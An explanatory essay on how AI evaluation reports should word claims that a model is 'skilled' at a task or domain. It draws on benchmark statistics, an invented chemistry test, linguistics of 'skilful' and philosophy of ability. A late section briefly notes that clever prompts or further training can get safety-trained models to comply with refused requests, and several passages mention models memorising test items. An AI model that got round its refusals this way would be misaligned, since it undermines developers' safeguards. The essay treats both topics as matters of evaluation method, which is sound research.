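# How evaluation reports should describe a model's skill at named tasks and domains

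## What a report says when it calls a model skilled at chemistry

Organisations that build or test AI models publish evaluation reports, which give a model's test results and what the authors conclude from them. Many of the conclusions are short statements about ability, such as "strong at coding" or "skilled at chemistry". Such a statement is usually based on the number of correct answers to one particular list of questions. It is a broader claim than that number supports by itself, and a reader cannot work out the number from the statement alone.

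The most prominent kind of evaluation report is the system card, which a developer publishes when it releases a model. System cards developed from model cards. Samadi's *How Frontier AI Labs Present Safety Claims* describes the model card as a modest proposal for a short document to accompany a trained model, detailing its intended use and the data used to evaluate it. System cards carry more weight because regulators, journalists and future users turn to them to find out what a new model can do. They have also become routine. OpenAI's *Deployment safety* page lists them for language models and an image generator, with addenda for models that OpenAI has since updated.

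### Items, labels and scores

A benchmark is a fixed collection of questions or problems, called items, with a rule for scoring the answers. Freiesleben and Zezulka (2025), in *The Benchmarking Epistemology*, compare benchmarks to intelligence tests, with models as the test-takers. One of their examples is MNIST, a benchmark whose items are small greyscale images of handwritten digits. The right answer to each item is a digit from 0 to 9, and current methods get about 99.87% of them right. Few people would say more about such a system than that it reads handwritten digits.

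Benchmarks for general-purpose models are broader, and their makers usually sort the items under category labels such as "chemistry" or "law". The score is most often the share of items the model got right, overall or under one label. It also depends on the prompt, the tools, the software around the model, the number of attempts and the scoring rule. For example, Anthropic (2026) gives two scores for Claude Sonnet 5 on a test of political even-handedness in the model summaries on its Transparency Hub. The model scored 86.2% when testers reached it directly, with no added instructions, and 95.7% on the company's website, where it follows standing instructions from Anthropic.

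A sentence that gives only the result on stated items under stated conditions is a score statement. A skill claim credits the model with competence at a named task or domain. An invented test makes it easier to compare them. Suppose that a benchmark has 100 items under the label "chemistry". A model gets one attempt at each, with no calculator and no web search, and a grader checks its answers against a key. The results, which are as fictitious as the test, look like this:

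| Kind of item | Items | Correct | Share correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recall of facts | 60 | 57 | 95% |
| Calculation | 30 | 24 | 80% |
| Finding a molecule's structure from its spectrum | 10 | 3 | 30% |
| All "chemistry" items | 100 | 84 | 84% |

A recall question might ask for the formula of a common compound, and a calculation question might ask for the volume of acid that neutralises a given amount of base. Other problems supply a spectrum, which is a record of how a substance absorbs radiation at different frequencies, and ask which molecule produced it.

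### From 84 correct answers to a skill

The authors of a report on this model could write any of these sentences:

1. The model answered 84 of these 100 items correctly.
2. The model would answer about 84% of questions like these correctly.
3. The model answers about 84% of chemistry questions correctly.
4. The model is skilled at chemistry.

*Measurement to Meaning* (Salaudeen, Reuel and colleagues, 2025) describes a similar progression in mathematics. A system correctly answers 15 of 20 questions from the International Mathematical Olympiad. An evaluator takes this as proficiency in competition-level algebra, and someone else then claims that the system has human-level mathematical reasoning. Each claim requires more to be true of the system than the last, though the score is the same.

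The phrase "questions like these" extends the claim to questions that nobody put to the model. A statistical guide from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) deals partly with this step. NIST's *New Report*, which announced the guide in February 2026, distinguishes benchmark accuracy, which is performance on the questions in the benchmark, from generalized accuracy, which is performance across the larger population of similar questions. An estimate of generalized accuracy has more uncertainty, because a different draw of questions would have given a different score. If the 100 chemistry items were a random sample from a large stock, the standard error would be √(0.84 × 0.16 / 100), or about 3.7 percentage points, and a 95% confidence interval would run from roughly 77% to 91%. A rival model with 80 correct answers did worse on these items, but it is much less certain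 that it would do worse on the next hundred. NIST notes that two models can differ significantly in benchmark accuracy without differing significantly in generalized accuracy.

Freiesleben and Zezulka name three conditions that together justify the step: the test items are independent of the model (for example, its developer did not train it on them), they are independent draws from a single distribution, and there are enough of them. Weaker versions of these conditions are sometimes enough, they add. Jo and Wilson (2025), in *Position*, point out that a benchmark typically includes only one hand-written phrasing of each question, although models are sensitive to superficial rewording. Adding more questions of this kind would not show how the model performs on other phrasings.

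Changing "questions like these" to "chemistry questions" replaces a description of the test with the name of a domain. A task is a definite piece of work with a recognisable result, such as balancing an equation or finding a structure from a spectrum. A domain is a field that includes many tasks, and nobody has a complete list of the tasks in chemistry. Any such list would include planning the synthesis of a new compound and judging whether a reaction is safe to run at ten times the volume, but the invented benchmark tests neither.

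The benchmark's makers also decided how much each included task counts, by writing six recall questions for every spectrum problem. If the three kinds of item had equal weight, the same answers would give (95 + 80 + 30) / 3, or about 68%. Neither 84% nor 68% is the model's true score "at chemistry", because the right weights depend on the purpose. A school examiner would choose very different weights from an analytical laboratory. Freiesleben and Zezulka discuss the same step from score to domain for ImageNet, a large benchmark of labelled photographs, and treat it as two inferences beyond the statistical one. Researchers extrapolate from ImageNet to other image-sorting problems, and they also take the score as a measure of image classification in general. Each inference needs its own support. The choice of name matters too, since descriptions that pick out exactly the same tasks may still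 imply different things about a model.

The word "skilled" replaces the percentage with a comparison to an unnamed group. First-year students might average 50 on the invented test and working chemists 95, or the reverse if the recall questions come straight from a first-year syllabus. The group could also be other models. Developers sometimes name the group. *Validating Claims About AI* (2025), a Stanford HAI brief for policymakers, cites OpenAI's claim of "human-level performance" on graduate exams for GPT-4 and Anthropic's claim of "graduate-level reasoning capabilities" for Claude.

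Naming the group helps, but a standard built for people may not fit a model. NIST's statisticians estimated the difficulty of each question for 22 language models on GPQA-Diamond, a benchmark of difficult questions in biology, physics and chemistry. Their estimates were only weakly related to the difficulty levels that the question writers had assigned, which ranged from hard undergraduate to expert. So an "expert" question is not necessarily harder for a model than an undergraduate one. The chemistry questions were also particularly difficult for these models. The writers could have written harder questions in chemistry, or the models as a group could have been weaker at it, and the models' answers alone are not enough to tell which.

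"Skilled" also suggests that the model can work through chemistry problems whose answers it doesn't already have, which takes more than recalling facts. In the example, 57 of the 84 correct answers are to recall questions. Stanford AIMS Lab's *Validity*, a textbook chapter on AI measurement, considers the extreme case of a "scientific reasoning" benchmark made up entirely of factual recall, and concludes that it would be poor support for a claim about reasoning, however reliable its scores were.

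A single test item can require both knowledge and skill. Jo and Wilson observe that one question in MMLU-Pro, a widely used benchmark of general understanding and reasoning, may draw on factual recall, command of language and several forms of reasoning. Spectrum problems also combine recall and reasoning. A chemist has to remember that a strong infrared absorption near 1,700 cm⁻¹ usually indicates a carbon–oxygen double bond, and then find a molecule that fits this signal and all the others. A high score can also come from memory rather than skill. Stanford AIMS Lab imagines a coding benchmark whose makers copied the items from a popular tutorial site, and on which the best models are those trained on the site. The scores are stable from run to run, but they reflect memorised solutions. A model could do well on the 30 chemistry calculations in the same way if its training text included worked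 versions of them.

Finally, a skill claim is a prediction. The 84 correct answers are the model's performance, or what it did when tested, while "skilled at chemistry" describes its capability, or what it would do across a range of cases that includes untested ones. Stanford AIMS Lab gives the example of a model that has answered 430 of 500 questions correctly. Saying that this model "has strong reasoning ability" means expecting it to succeed on differently worded items, in other task formats and in actual use. Whether a test supports such a prediction is a question of construct validity, the degree to which the test measures the property that people infer from its results.

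The forecast is least reliable for tasks whose scores are furthest from the average. Someone who reads that the model is skilled at chemistry will reasonably expect it to work out an unknown sample's structure from a spectrum more often than not. The model did so for 3 out of 10 items, and with so few items the 95% interval (by Wilson's method, which suits small samples) runs from about 11% to 60%. Tasks with the same average score can also differ in how consistent the results are. In NIST's analysis, models averaged roughly 83% both on word problems about simple tables and on judging whether logical arguments were valid. Repeated attempts at the same question gave fairly consistent results on the table problems but varied more on the logic problems. A user who asks a question once would want to know which of these patterns the chemistry score resembles.

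### Who relies on the claim

Some readers of evaluation reports will never see the test items. *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, a draft guide that NIST opened for comment in January 2026, lists business decision-makers, procurement specialists and technical integrators among the people who use such reports. A buyer who hasn't seen the items might take "skilled at chemistry" as a reason to use the invented model to identify unknown samples, which, judging by the test, it would get wrong about seven times in ten. A journalist is likely to repeat the short sentence and leave out the table.

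Regulators also rely on these results. Salaudeen and colleagues note that Article 51 of the EU AI Act refers to benchmarks as indicators for classifying general-purpose models as posing systemic risk, and that this classification gives a model's developer considerably more obligations. If the benchmarks do not capture the risk, the classification can create a false sense of security. Stanford HAI's brief argues that the gap between narrow tests and sweeping claims is already driving misguided policy and investment.

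A developer's safety team uses the claim to decide which protections a model gets. A model meets Anthropic's CB-1 threshold if people with basic technical training could get substantial help from it in producing chemical or biological weapons of a known kind. Anthropic treats Claude Sonnet 5.5 as having reached this threshold, and releases it with automated filters that try to detect and block requests for such help. Claude Opus 5.5, which Anthropic rates well above Sonnet 5.5 in the abilities relevant to developing new weapons, has broader safeguards, which also limit access to biology research capabilities that have both good and harmful uses. One harm of overstating a model's abilities is therefore that biologists lose access to legitimate help.

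Claims can also be too weak. Salaudeen and colleagues warn against discarding a test because its results don't support the broadest claim, since a narrow test can still give good evidence for a narrow claim. In the invented case, 57 correct answers out of 60 are decent evidence that the model will answer similar recall questions, whatever they show about chemistry in general. A safety team that looked at the three solved spectrum problems and wrote "not skilled at chemistry" could overlook that evidence. A novice trying to make a known weapon may not need to work out a structure from a spectrum, and may lack the kind of facts the model recalls 95% of the time.

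## Whether two descriptions of the same tasks can say different things

A report's author can usually describe one set of test items in several ways. The 30 calculations in the invented chemistry test are also arithmetic problems, and many of them depend on ratios. One author might conclude from the 24 correct answers that the model is skilled at chemical calculation, and another that it is skilled at ratios. Whether these are the same claim depends partly on how the word "skilled" works. Linguists have argued about the related word "skilful" since around 1970, mostly using surgeons and violinists as examples, and not all of their findings about people apply to tasks.

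### Skilful surgeons and skilful violinists

Many adjectives combine with nouns by simple overlap. Morzycki (2013), in *Modification*, gives the example of Floyd, a Canadian surgeon who is also an arsonist. Floyd is therefore a Canadian arsonist, because a Canadian surgeon is anyone who belongs both to the set of Canadians and to the set of surgeons. "Skilful" does not allow this inference. Partee (2007), in *Compositionality and coercion in semantics*, sets out the standard counterexample:

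- Francis is a skilful surgeon.
- Francis is a violinist.
- Therefore, Francis is a skilful violinist.

Both premises can be true while the conclusion is false. The first premise alone implies only that Francis is a surgeon, so the skilful surgeons are a subset of the surgeons. There is no general set of skilful people for the surgeons to overlap with. Morzycki remarks that the closest anyone could get is the set of everybody who is skilful at anything, which isn't what "skilful" means.

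The explanation Partee reports goes back to Hans Kamp, Terence Parsons, Romaine Clark and Richard Montague, who built it into his formal treatment of English in 1970. They took the meaning of an adjective to be a function from properties to properties. "Skilful" takes the property of being a surgeon and returns the property of being a skilful surgeon. Given the property of being a violinist, it returns the different property of being a skilful violinist. The same treatment works for "alleged", even though an alleged murderer may not be a murderer.

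A simpler function might seem to do the job, one that takes a set of people and returns some of them. Keenan (2015), in *Individuals Explained Away*, shows why it would not. The extension of a noun is the set of individuals it applies to. Suppose that a town has three heart surgeons, Ana, Ben and Carla, and that they also happen to be its only portrait painters. Ana and Ben operate well and paint badly, while Carla paints well and operates badly. Write p for the property of being a heart surgeon, q for the property of being a portrait painter, and F for "skilful". Then:

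- ext(p) = ext(q) = {Ana, Ben, Carla}
- ext(F(p)) = {Ana, Ben}
- ext(F(q)) = {Carla}

Keenan's general statement is that ext(p) = ext(q) is compatible with ext(F(p)) ≠ ext(F(q)). A function that took only the set {Ana, Ben, Carla} as input would have to give the same result both times, so "skilful" must depend on something else in the noun's meaning. Keenan calls this the intension and describes it as what a person has to know to tell whether someone is a surgeon or a painter. Two descriptions are coextensive if they have the same extension, and a phrase is intensional if swapping one coextensive description for another in it can change whether the claim is true.

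Not every modifier is intensional. In the same town, the female heart surgeons and the female portrait painters are the same people. Partee also puts "large" in this group, although a large house need not be a large building. The noun changes the standard of size, and the rest of the sentence can change it too. In her example, "a really tall snowman" means one height when a two-year-old built it and another when a class of linguistics students did. If the standard stays the same, the large houses on a street with no other buildings are also the large buildings on that street.

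*Semantics of Adjectival Modification*, a set of lecture notes, recounts an objection about size words by the philosopher Mark Platts. It uses the terms "renate" (a creature with a kidney) and "cordate" (a creature with a heart), which happen to apply to the same creatures. Platts thought that Felix might be a big renate without being a big cordate, because people judge size by what would be normal for such creatures, and conditions might be abnormal for the growth of one kind and not the other. Even if he is right, only the standard for "big" differs between the two descriptions, since Felix's size stays the same.

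Like "female", "scored 84% on" stays true of the same things however they are accurately described. Suppose the makers of the invented test wrote all 100 chemistry items in March and no other items that month. A model that scored 84% on the chemistry items then also scored 84% on the items written in March, under the same test conditions. The second statement would be odd in a report, but it can't be false if the first is true.

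### From people to tasks

Evaluation reports usually call a model "skilled at chemistry" rather than "a skilful chemist", but the two phrases are closely related in meaning. As Morzycki says, a skilful surgeon has to be skilful at surgery, and a skilful arsonist at arson. The noun identifies the activity. Without a noun, as in "Olga is skilful", the listener doesn't know what she is skilful at unless the conversation is already about surgery. Headings in reports also identify the activity, so readers will take a sentence under "Chemistry" that calls the model highly skilled as a claim about chemistry.

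Still, the result about surgeons does not directly apply to redescribed tests. In the town with three surgeons, the same people operate and paint, but the two activities have almost nothing in common, so it is unsurprising that someone can be skilled at only one. When an evaluator redescribes a test, the tasks stay the same. Keenan's example shows that a full list of the people who practise something does not determine which of them are skilful, but it does not show that a full list of tasks fails to determine what a model is skilled at.

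Another explanation of the surgeon case does not use intensions. The lecture notes attribute the idea behind it to the linguist Sally McConnell-Ginet. Suppose that everyone who eats also cooks, and everyone who cooks also eats. Olga may still eat fish without cooking fish, because people always eat something and cook something, and the two things can differ. Nobody infers from this that "fish" is sensitive to hidden aspects of the verb's meaning. Dancing and singing work in much the same way, since each involves a performance, and someone's dance can be beautiful while their song is ugly.

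In the linguist Richard Larson's account of adjectives, which de Groote and Bernard (2025) discuss in *Perspective on individuals*, "skilful" describes what a person does rather than the person. Roughly, Olga is a skilful dancer if her dancing is generally skilful. This correctly allows someone to be a skilful surgeon but not a skilful painter, since operating and painting are different activities. But the account seems to allow no difference in skill between two descriptions of the same task. If a model makes one attempt at an item that fits both descriptions, there is only one performance to assess.

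De Groote and Bernard's own proposal makes finer distinctions. They let "skilful" describe a perspective on a person, such as John as a singer or John as a dancer, and they compare this to a theory on which a buying and a selling can be two perspectives on the same underlying thing. Applied to models, the proposal would allow a system to be skilled at a task under one description and not under another. It doesn't show that such differences exist, however, and it is better to look for evidence of them in the tasks directly.

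### A task's description and its dataset

In *Language Tasks and Language Games*, Schlangen (2019) defines a language task as a mapping from inputs to outputs, where the inputs, the outputs or both contain natural language. Researchers specify the mapping with an informal description, such as "translate this sentence", which Schlangen calls intensional. Often they also specify it extensionally, with a dataset of input–output pairs. This report calls the wording a task description and the tasks it picks out a task set. A dataset is normally only a sample of the task set.

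Verifying a dataset means checking that each output is correct for its input, given the task description. Validating it is less formal and means arguing that the examples represent the described task well. Schlangen imagines a dataset that consists entirely of pictures of giraffes with accurate sentences about them. It would pass verification and might be a good sample of giraffe image description, but it would be a poor sample of image description in general.

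An evaluator therefore cannot choose between these names for the score by verification alone. *BenchBrowser* (2026), a study of a tool that retrieves test items relevant to a given use, provides a more realistic example. In a search for items on "writing programming functions", the coverage leaned heavily towards Python. Someone who needs functions in another language would want to know that before relying on the score.

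### Where the descriptions coincide

"The same tasks" can mean the same tested items, the same existing tasks or the same possible tasks. The answer to this section's question is different for each.

If every image in a dataset shows a giraffe, "image description" and "giraffe image description" fit the tested items equally well, but the first also covers other pictures, such as those of bridges. A model could be good at describing giraffes and very bad at describing bridges. It would then be true that the model is skilled at giraffe image description and false that it is skilled at image description. The difference in the tasks covered is enough to explain this. Most disputes about benchmark labels probably also involve descriptions that fit the same test items but cover different tasks.

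Two descriptions less often match on every task that exists. Suppose, though it is almost certainly false, that nobody has ever set a spectrum problem about a molecule with more than 40 carbon atoms. Then "finding structures from spectra" and "finding structures with at most 40 carbon atoms from spectra" cover the same problems in every textbook, exam and benchmark. But a chemist could still write a problem about a larger molecule. If the model would fail such problems, saying it is skilled at the first task overstates its capability, while saying it is skilled at the second does not. Here "skilled at" is intensional in the ordinary sense, because a claim that a model is skilled is a prediction, and its truth depends on tasks that could exist as well as those that do.

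The remaining case is two descriptions that pick out the same tasks in every possible situation. On the usual treatment, which derives from Montague, the intension of a phrase is a rule that gives its extension (the things it applies to) in each possible situation, so these two descriptions have the same intension. If replacing one with the other could change a skill claim from true to false, "skilled at" would be hyperintensional, which means sensitive to differences in wording or concept between phrases with the same intension.

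### Balancing an equation

Methane burns in oxygen to give carbon dioxide and water. A typical school exercise prints the reaction without its numbers,

CH₄ + O₂ → CO₂ + H₂O,

and asks the student to balance it, which means choosing how many molecules of each substance take part so that no atoms appear or vanish. Let the four numbers be a, b, c and d, in the order in which the substances appear. Each element then gives an equation:

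- Carbon: a = c
- Hydrogen: 4a = 2d
- Oxygen: 2b = 2c + d

Setting a = 1 gives c = 1 and d = 2 from the first two equations. Then 2b = 4, so b = 2. The solution is (1, 2, 1, 2), and the balanced reaction is CH₄ + 2O₂ → CO₂ + 2H₂O. Any multiple of these four numbers is also a solution, but by convention we use the smallest positive whole numbers.

So the student who balanced the reaction has also found the smallest positive whole-number solution of a small system of linear equations. The two tasks are equivalent only when every solution is a multiple of a single one, as happens here with four unknowns and three independent equations. When carbon burns to give both carbon monoxide and carbon dioxide, C + O₂ → CO + CO₂, there are four unknowns and only two equations. Both (3, 2, 2, 1) and (4, 3, 2, 2) conserve every atom, and neither is a multiple of the other. The smallest solution is still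 (3, 2, 2, 1), but a chemist has no reason to prefer it without knowing how much of each gas forms.

If a reaction has only one independent solution, and all its coefficients are positive, the two descriptions must mean the same thing, because balancing the reaction means finding the smallest whole numbers that conserve atoms. The printed item must also stay the same. A model given the three equations in a, b, c and d has a different task from one given the chemical formulas, because someone has already counted the atoms.

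Even so, the descriptions lead a reader to expect different things. Someone who reads that a model is skilled at balancing chemical equations will probably expect it to work out that burning 16 grams of methane takes 64 grams of oxygen, to notice when a proposed reaction has left out a product, and to balance charge as well as atoms when there are ions. Someone who reads that the model is skilled at solving small linear systems will expect it to find the currents in a simple circuit, or to handle a system that has a negative solution or no solution.

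A student who balances reactions by trial and error could meet the chemist's expectations but not the electrician's. A program that counts atoms and then eliminates unknowns mechanically might meet only the electrician's. This could happen even if the student and the program both balanced every reaction they were given.

Part of this difference arises because the shorthand "small linear systems" covers far more than the exact description, "the smallest positive whole-number solution of the conservation equations for a printed reaction". For example, x + y = 7, x − y = 1 is a small linear system that has nothing to do with atoms. A report that moved from balancing chemical equations to linear systems in general would cover more tasks, so its new claim could be false even if the old one was true. The harder question is whether any difference remains when both descriptions are exact.

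### Choosing a description to predict from

The philosopher Nelson Goodman posed a puzzle in the 1950s about which descriptions support predictions. Every emerald examined before some time t is green. Goodman invented the word "grue" for things that are either examined before t and green, or not examined before t and blue. The emeralds examined so far are therefore also grue. "All emeralds are green" and "all emeralds are grue" fit this evidence equally well, but they imply different colors for emeralds first examined after t. Nearly everyone predicts green, and Goodman asked why "green" is the better word for making predictions.

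Reynolds (2026), in *When Benchmark Inferences Do Not Compose*, applies the puzzle to AI tests. A model's success on a set of legal questions fits "general legal reasoning" and "answering legal questions from supplied texts" equally well. It may also fit "recognising patterns in questions drawn from familiar sources". These descriptions imply the same results on every scored item, but different results when a user asks the model to look up the current law and write a memo with citations. More questions of the same kind may not help to choose between them. Raising the number of items in the invented chemistry test from 100 to 10,000 would cut the standard error to a tenth, but all the rival descriptions would still fit the results if the same rule generated the new items.

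A model's training cutoff produces something fairly similar to "grue", even though evaluators don't invent such words, as Reynolds concedes. If a chemistry benchmark is old, a model's record on it fits both "answers chemistry questions" and "answers chemistry questions that were online before its training ended". Only the first description implies that the model can answer new questions.

Goodman himself answered that "green" is entrenched, meaning that it has a long history of successful predictions, while "grue" has none. By that standard, "chemistry" is a good category for describing people's skill, because teachers have long used one chemistry exam to predict results on the next. Its record with language models is much shorter, and NIST's findings on question difficulty suggest that expectations formed on people may not carry over. Other philosophers put more weight on causes and background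 theory. An evaluator who knew that a model balanced reactions by counting atoms and eliminating unknowns would have a reason to predict success with circuits, however well entrenched the word "chemistry" may be.

Reynolds does not take a side. He asks evaluators to state the rule they use to extend a result to new cases, so that others can check it. He also warns against calling a benchmark suitable for prediction without saying what it is meant to predict, because the same score can be good evidence about further questions from one template but poor evidence about open-ended professional work.

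In the balancing example, Goodman's problem arises outside the task set, because no further reaction will separate the two exact descriptions. They differ in the neighbouring tasks to which they direct attention, some in chemistry and some in mathematics. Schlangen distinguishes two versions of the claim that a task requires a certain capability. The strong version is that a model of the capability built for this task would also serve for other tasks that need it. The weak version covers only the capability "as required by" the task. The results on balancing support a claim about linear algebra as required by balancing. Further tests are needed to determine whether they support any claim about linear algebra elsewhere.

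### Truth, suggestion or neither

Someone might object that "skilful" is just relative to a standard that changes with context, as "tall" is. This would explain much of the balancing example. "Skilled at balancing equations" suggests a comparison with chemistry students, while "skilled at small linear systems" may suggest one with engineers or a computer algebra program. A model that balances 90% of simple reactions might do well compared with the students but poorly compared with the program. The first description could then be true and the second false, even though the tasks and results were the same.

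This is partly right, since "skilled" nearly always involves an unnamed comparison. But the word also depends on an activity, which is a separate matter. Partee reports a test by the linguist Muffy Siegel. Words like "tall" take a phrase with "for" that names a comparison group, as in "tall for an East Coast mountain", while "skilful" takes a phrase with "as", as in "skilful as a surgeon". Morzycki uses both in "For an arthritic 90-year-old, Olga is skillful as a surgeon." Even with the comparison group fixed, it doesn't follow that a skilful surgeon is a skilful violinist. A report can therefore deal with a shifting standard by naming the group. If two claims about balancing both compare the model with first-year chemistry students and still seem to differ, the standard is not the reason.

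One possible reason is that the exact descriptions differ in truth conditions, the circumstances in which a sentence would be true. Keenan's idea of an intension gives this some support. A person has to know what the formulas mean to recognise a correctly balanced reaction, and has to know some algebra to recognise a solution of linear equations. These are different things to know even if they never lead to different verdicts. It also sounds wrong to say that a child who balances reactions by trial and error, and has never heard of an unknown, is skilled at solving linear equations. De Groote and Bernard report that Larson says a skilful dancer need not be a skilful singer even if, by necessity, all dancers were singers and all singers were dancers.

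Larson's judgement about dancers is convincing, but it concerns two different activities, dancing and singing, that are necessarily done by the same people. It doesn't show that one activity with two names can be done skilfully under only one of them, and his theory, which assesses performances, would give no basis for distinguishing the two descriptions. The child is a better example, but "solving linear equations" may sound wrong there only because it suggests a method, with letters and written working, that the child does not use. "Reliably finds the numbers that satisfy the conservation equations" describes the same success and sounds much less wrong.

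On another view, the exact descriptions have the same truth conditions and differ only in what they suggest. A speaker can withdraw a suggestion without contradiction, but not part of a sentence's meaning. "Francis is a skilful surgeon, but he isn't a surgeon" contradicts itself. An evaluator can write without contradiction, "The model is skilled at finding the smallest whole-number solutions of conservation equations for printed reactions, but it can't solve the equations for a circuit," or "The model is skilled at balancing reactions, but it can't work out how much oxygen they use." The expectations about circuits and masses therefore look like suggestions. This seems the better account of exact and necessarily coextensive descriptions, although the evidence consists of judgements about a few sentences, which people may not share.

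The choice of words may still be harmful. The defence covers only exact descriptions, and when an author shortens one to a familiar label, the claim may become false rather than just misleading. For example, "The model is skilled at small linear systems, but it can't solve the ones for circuits" is close to a contradiction, because circuits give rise to a great many small linear systems. A buyer who acts on a misleading suggestion is also no better off for learning that the sentence didn't strictly state it. How often readers take such hints is a question for experiments.

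A more radical position holds that a skill is nothing beyond success on a set of tasks. On this view, any two descriptions of the set attribute the same skill, so their wording gives us nothing to argue about. The position is attractive because anyone can check success on a set of tasks, whereas nobody can look inside a model and find its skill at chemistry. It also discourages authors from inferring broad abilities from modest scores. Schlangen notes that the statement "task T involves the capability to do task T" is trivially correct, and someone tired of inflated claims might be content to claim no more than that.

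The difficulty is to say which set. If it is only the tested items, a lookup table containing their 100 answers is skilled at chemistry. Schlangen describes a similar case in an early dataset for visual question answering, where a system answers questions about a picture. Models that never received the pictures performed competitively, because so much could be guessed from the questions. Researchers concluded that the dataset was faulty, rather than that these models were good at answering questions about pictures, and built a less biased dataset.

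If the set includes tasks that nobody has tested, a list is not enough, and the evaluator has to give a rule for what belongs in the set. Reynolds's method for checking evaluation arguments requires such a rule for generating or including cases. But a rule is a description, so the evaluator again faces Goodman's problem of choosing among descriptions. The evaluator also needs some reason to expect the model to succeed on the untested tasks.

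In 1955 the psychologists Lee Cronbach and Paul Meehl argued against identifying an ability with a test result. A construct, their word for a property such as reasoning ability, "is not 'reduced' to the observations", as Reynolds quotes them. It gets its meaning from a network of predicted relations to other properties and to things people can observe, which they called a nomological network. *Establishing Construct Validity in LLM Capability Benchmarks Requires Nomological Networks* (2026) applies their approach to AI and concludes that if two teams independently build good tests of "sequence continuation", models' scores on the two tests should correlate strongly.

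If scores on two tests of the same named skill correlated only weakly, most evaluators would suspect a problem with one of the tests or with the shared name. Someone who equates a skill with success on a set of items would have no reason to suspect either, because two sets would be two skills. Evaluators evidently mean more by the name than success on the items in either test, and part of what they mean is that the successes are not a coincidence.

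## What must be true, and what must be shown, for a claim of skill

The invented model could be skilled at chemistry even if 100 items are too few to show it, and it could answer 84 of them correctly without being skilled at chemistry. The conditions that make a skill claim true are therefore different from the evidence that would justify an author in making it. Philosophers have worked on the conditions for truth, mostly by adapting older theories of human ability, while the standards of evidence come largely from psychological testing.

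### Kevin and the vases

In *What is it for a Machine Learning Model to Have a Capability?*, Harding and Sharadin ask what makes sentences of the form "model M is able to do X" true. Their running example is Kevin, who has to tell Ming dynasty vases from forgeries. If he correctly calls one vase a forgery, he may just have guessed. An evaluator would want to see him judge many vases, and the more reliably he gets them right, the better the evidence that he has the ability.

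Reliability matters for models too. Harding and Sharadin imagine a program, UNIFORM, that ignores its input and picks each piece of its answer at random from a language model's vocabulary. It has a tiny chance of printing any answer, including a perfect solution to a spectrum problem. Nobody who found that solution among billions of failures would say that UNIFORM is skilled at chemistry. But how reliable a model has to be depends on the purpose. If the worry is that a model might produce hate speech, one instance may be enough.

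Failures can also mislead. Kevin might misjudge vases in a dark room, but he still has his ability. Harding and Sharadin take this distinction between competence and performance from the linguist Noam Chomsky. An unhelpful prompt may similarly hide a language model's ability. Models often do better when the prompt contains solved examples or an instruction to reason step by step. In one study that Harding and Sharadin cite, researchers significantly improved models' results on a set of abstract puzzles just by changing how the software split text into units. The invented model's score of 3 out of 10 on spectrum problems might partly reflect how the test's makers typed out the spectra.

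An evaluator has to decide what counts as part of the model to separate it from the conditions of a test. Harding and Sharadin take a language model to be the function that its architecture and learned parameters compute. They count the prompt, sampling settings, content filters and the like as test conditions. They see this as largely a convention, and suggest treating a component as part of the model if evaluators keep it the same in every test. In their terms, adding a calculator changes the conditions but not the model, although a sufficiently complex system of linked calls would be a new model.

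Harding and Sharadin reject the natural definition that a model can do X if it reliably does X under some set of test conditions, which they think is close to what most people in machine learning use. They object that even reliable success can be a coincidence. Kevin may have seen all these vases before and memorised which were forgeries, or he may be picking out the vases in the worst condition, which in this collection happen to be the forgeries. Either way, he could be right about every vase in the room and still be no good at judging the next one.

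In their simpler example, a user tells a language model to output 57 whatever the question is, and then asks for the sum of 23 and 34. The model outputs 57, which is correct, but this is no evidence that it can add. Similar things happen in real tests. BERT, an early language model, scored well on benchmarks that test whether a system can tell if one statement follows from others. McCoy and colleagues showed in 2019 that a few rules of thumb, such as answering yes when the statements share enough words, largely explained these scores. BERT did worse on items they wrote so that the rules gave the wrong answer. Another group, testing GPT-4 on cause and effect, found that it had memorised most of a well-known dataset of such questions.

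### What it means for a model to "try"

To exclude coincidences, Harding and Sharadin add a condition about what the model is doing. Since the early twentieth century, some philosophers have held that people are able to do something if they would do it if they tried. Adapted to models, the analysis is roughly this:

> A model M can do X if and only if, under some set of test conditions, M reliably succeeds at X on the items where the best explanation of its output is that the output is directed at doing X.

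Harding and Sharadin call the part after "if" trying, for convenience, and do not assume that models have intentions. They also propose a practical test for it, in which the evaluator edits the prompt. A model counts as trying to do X if it meets two conditions:

- Its output changes when an edit changes the task.
- Its output stays the same when an edit makes no difference to the task.

Suppose a chemistry item asks how many grams of oxygen it takes to burn 16 grams of methane, and the answer is 64. If the amount of methane is halved, the model's answer should change to 32. If the question asks instead for "the mass of O₂ required", the answer should stay at 64. A model that had memorised the answer from a textbook might reply 64 every time, and so fail the first condition. A model that wrongly took the mass of an oxygen molecule to be 16 units instead of 32 would answer 32 for the full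 amount of methane and 16 for half of it. Both answers are wrong, but they change with the amount of methane as they should, so they count as failed attempts at the task.

The same test applies to the answer 57. If the evaluator replaces 23 with 24, the model still outputs 57, so it isn't adding. A better explanation is that it repeats whatever number the user names, which the evaluator can check by naming a different one. To rule out a rival explanation, an evaluator needs to edit the input so that the competing explanations predict different outputs.

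The evaluator then discards the outputs that were not attempts and works out the success rate on the rest. If 14 of the invented model's 24 correct calculations were memorised answers, and 2 of its 6 errors were refusals to discuss a toxic substance, 14 attempts remain. Of these, 10 were correct, so the rate falls from 80% to about 71%. The smaller sample also widens the 95% interval (again by Wilson's method) from 63–90% to 45–88%. Harding and Sharadin advise caution about claiming an ability when a model tries on only a narrow range of items.

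This procedure suits calculations better than recall. When a question asks for the formula of a common compound, remembering the answer is the task, so an evaluator who rewords the question can check only whether the model remembers the fact or just a familiar question. It is unclear how much rewording would be enough. For some tasks, such as translation, almost any edit to the input changes the task, so evaluators cannot apply the second condition.

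Harding and Sharadin explain the effect of safety training in terms of whether a model tries to do a task. Developers train models to refuse harmful requests, but a clever prompt or a little further training can often get them to comply again. In their view, the model has usually kept the ability and become less likely to try. If a model refused every question about explosives, its score of zero on those questions would be poor evidence about its skill.

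If the training worked so well that no prompt could ever make the model try, we would naturally say it had lost the ability, even though it might still be true that it would succeed if it tried. Philosophers have found similar problems with people, such as a dancer who becomes so nervous when she tries to dance that she just flails about. One known fix is to say that someone can do X if trying *some* action available to them would typically lead them to do X. The dancer might dance by thinking only about the music. For a text-only model, Harding and Sharadin suggest as one option that an action is more available the more likely the model is to produce text that performs it. The drawback is that ability then depends partly on how likely a model is to behave in certain ways, which the distinction between competence and performance was meant to keep separate from ability.

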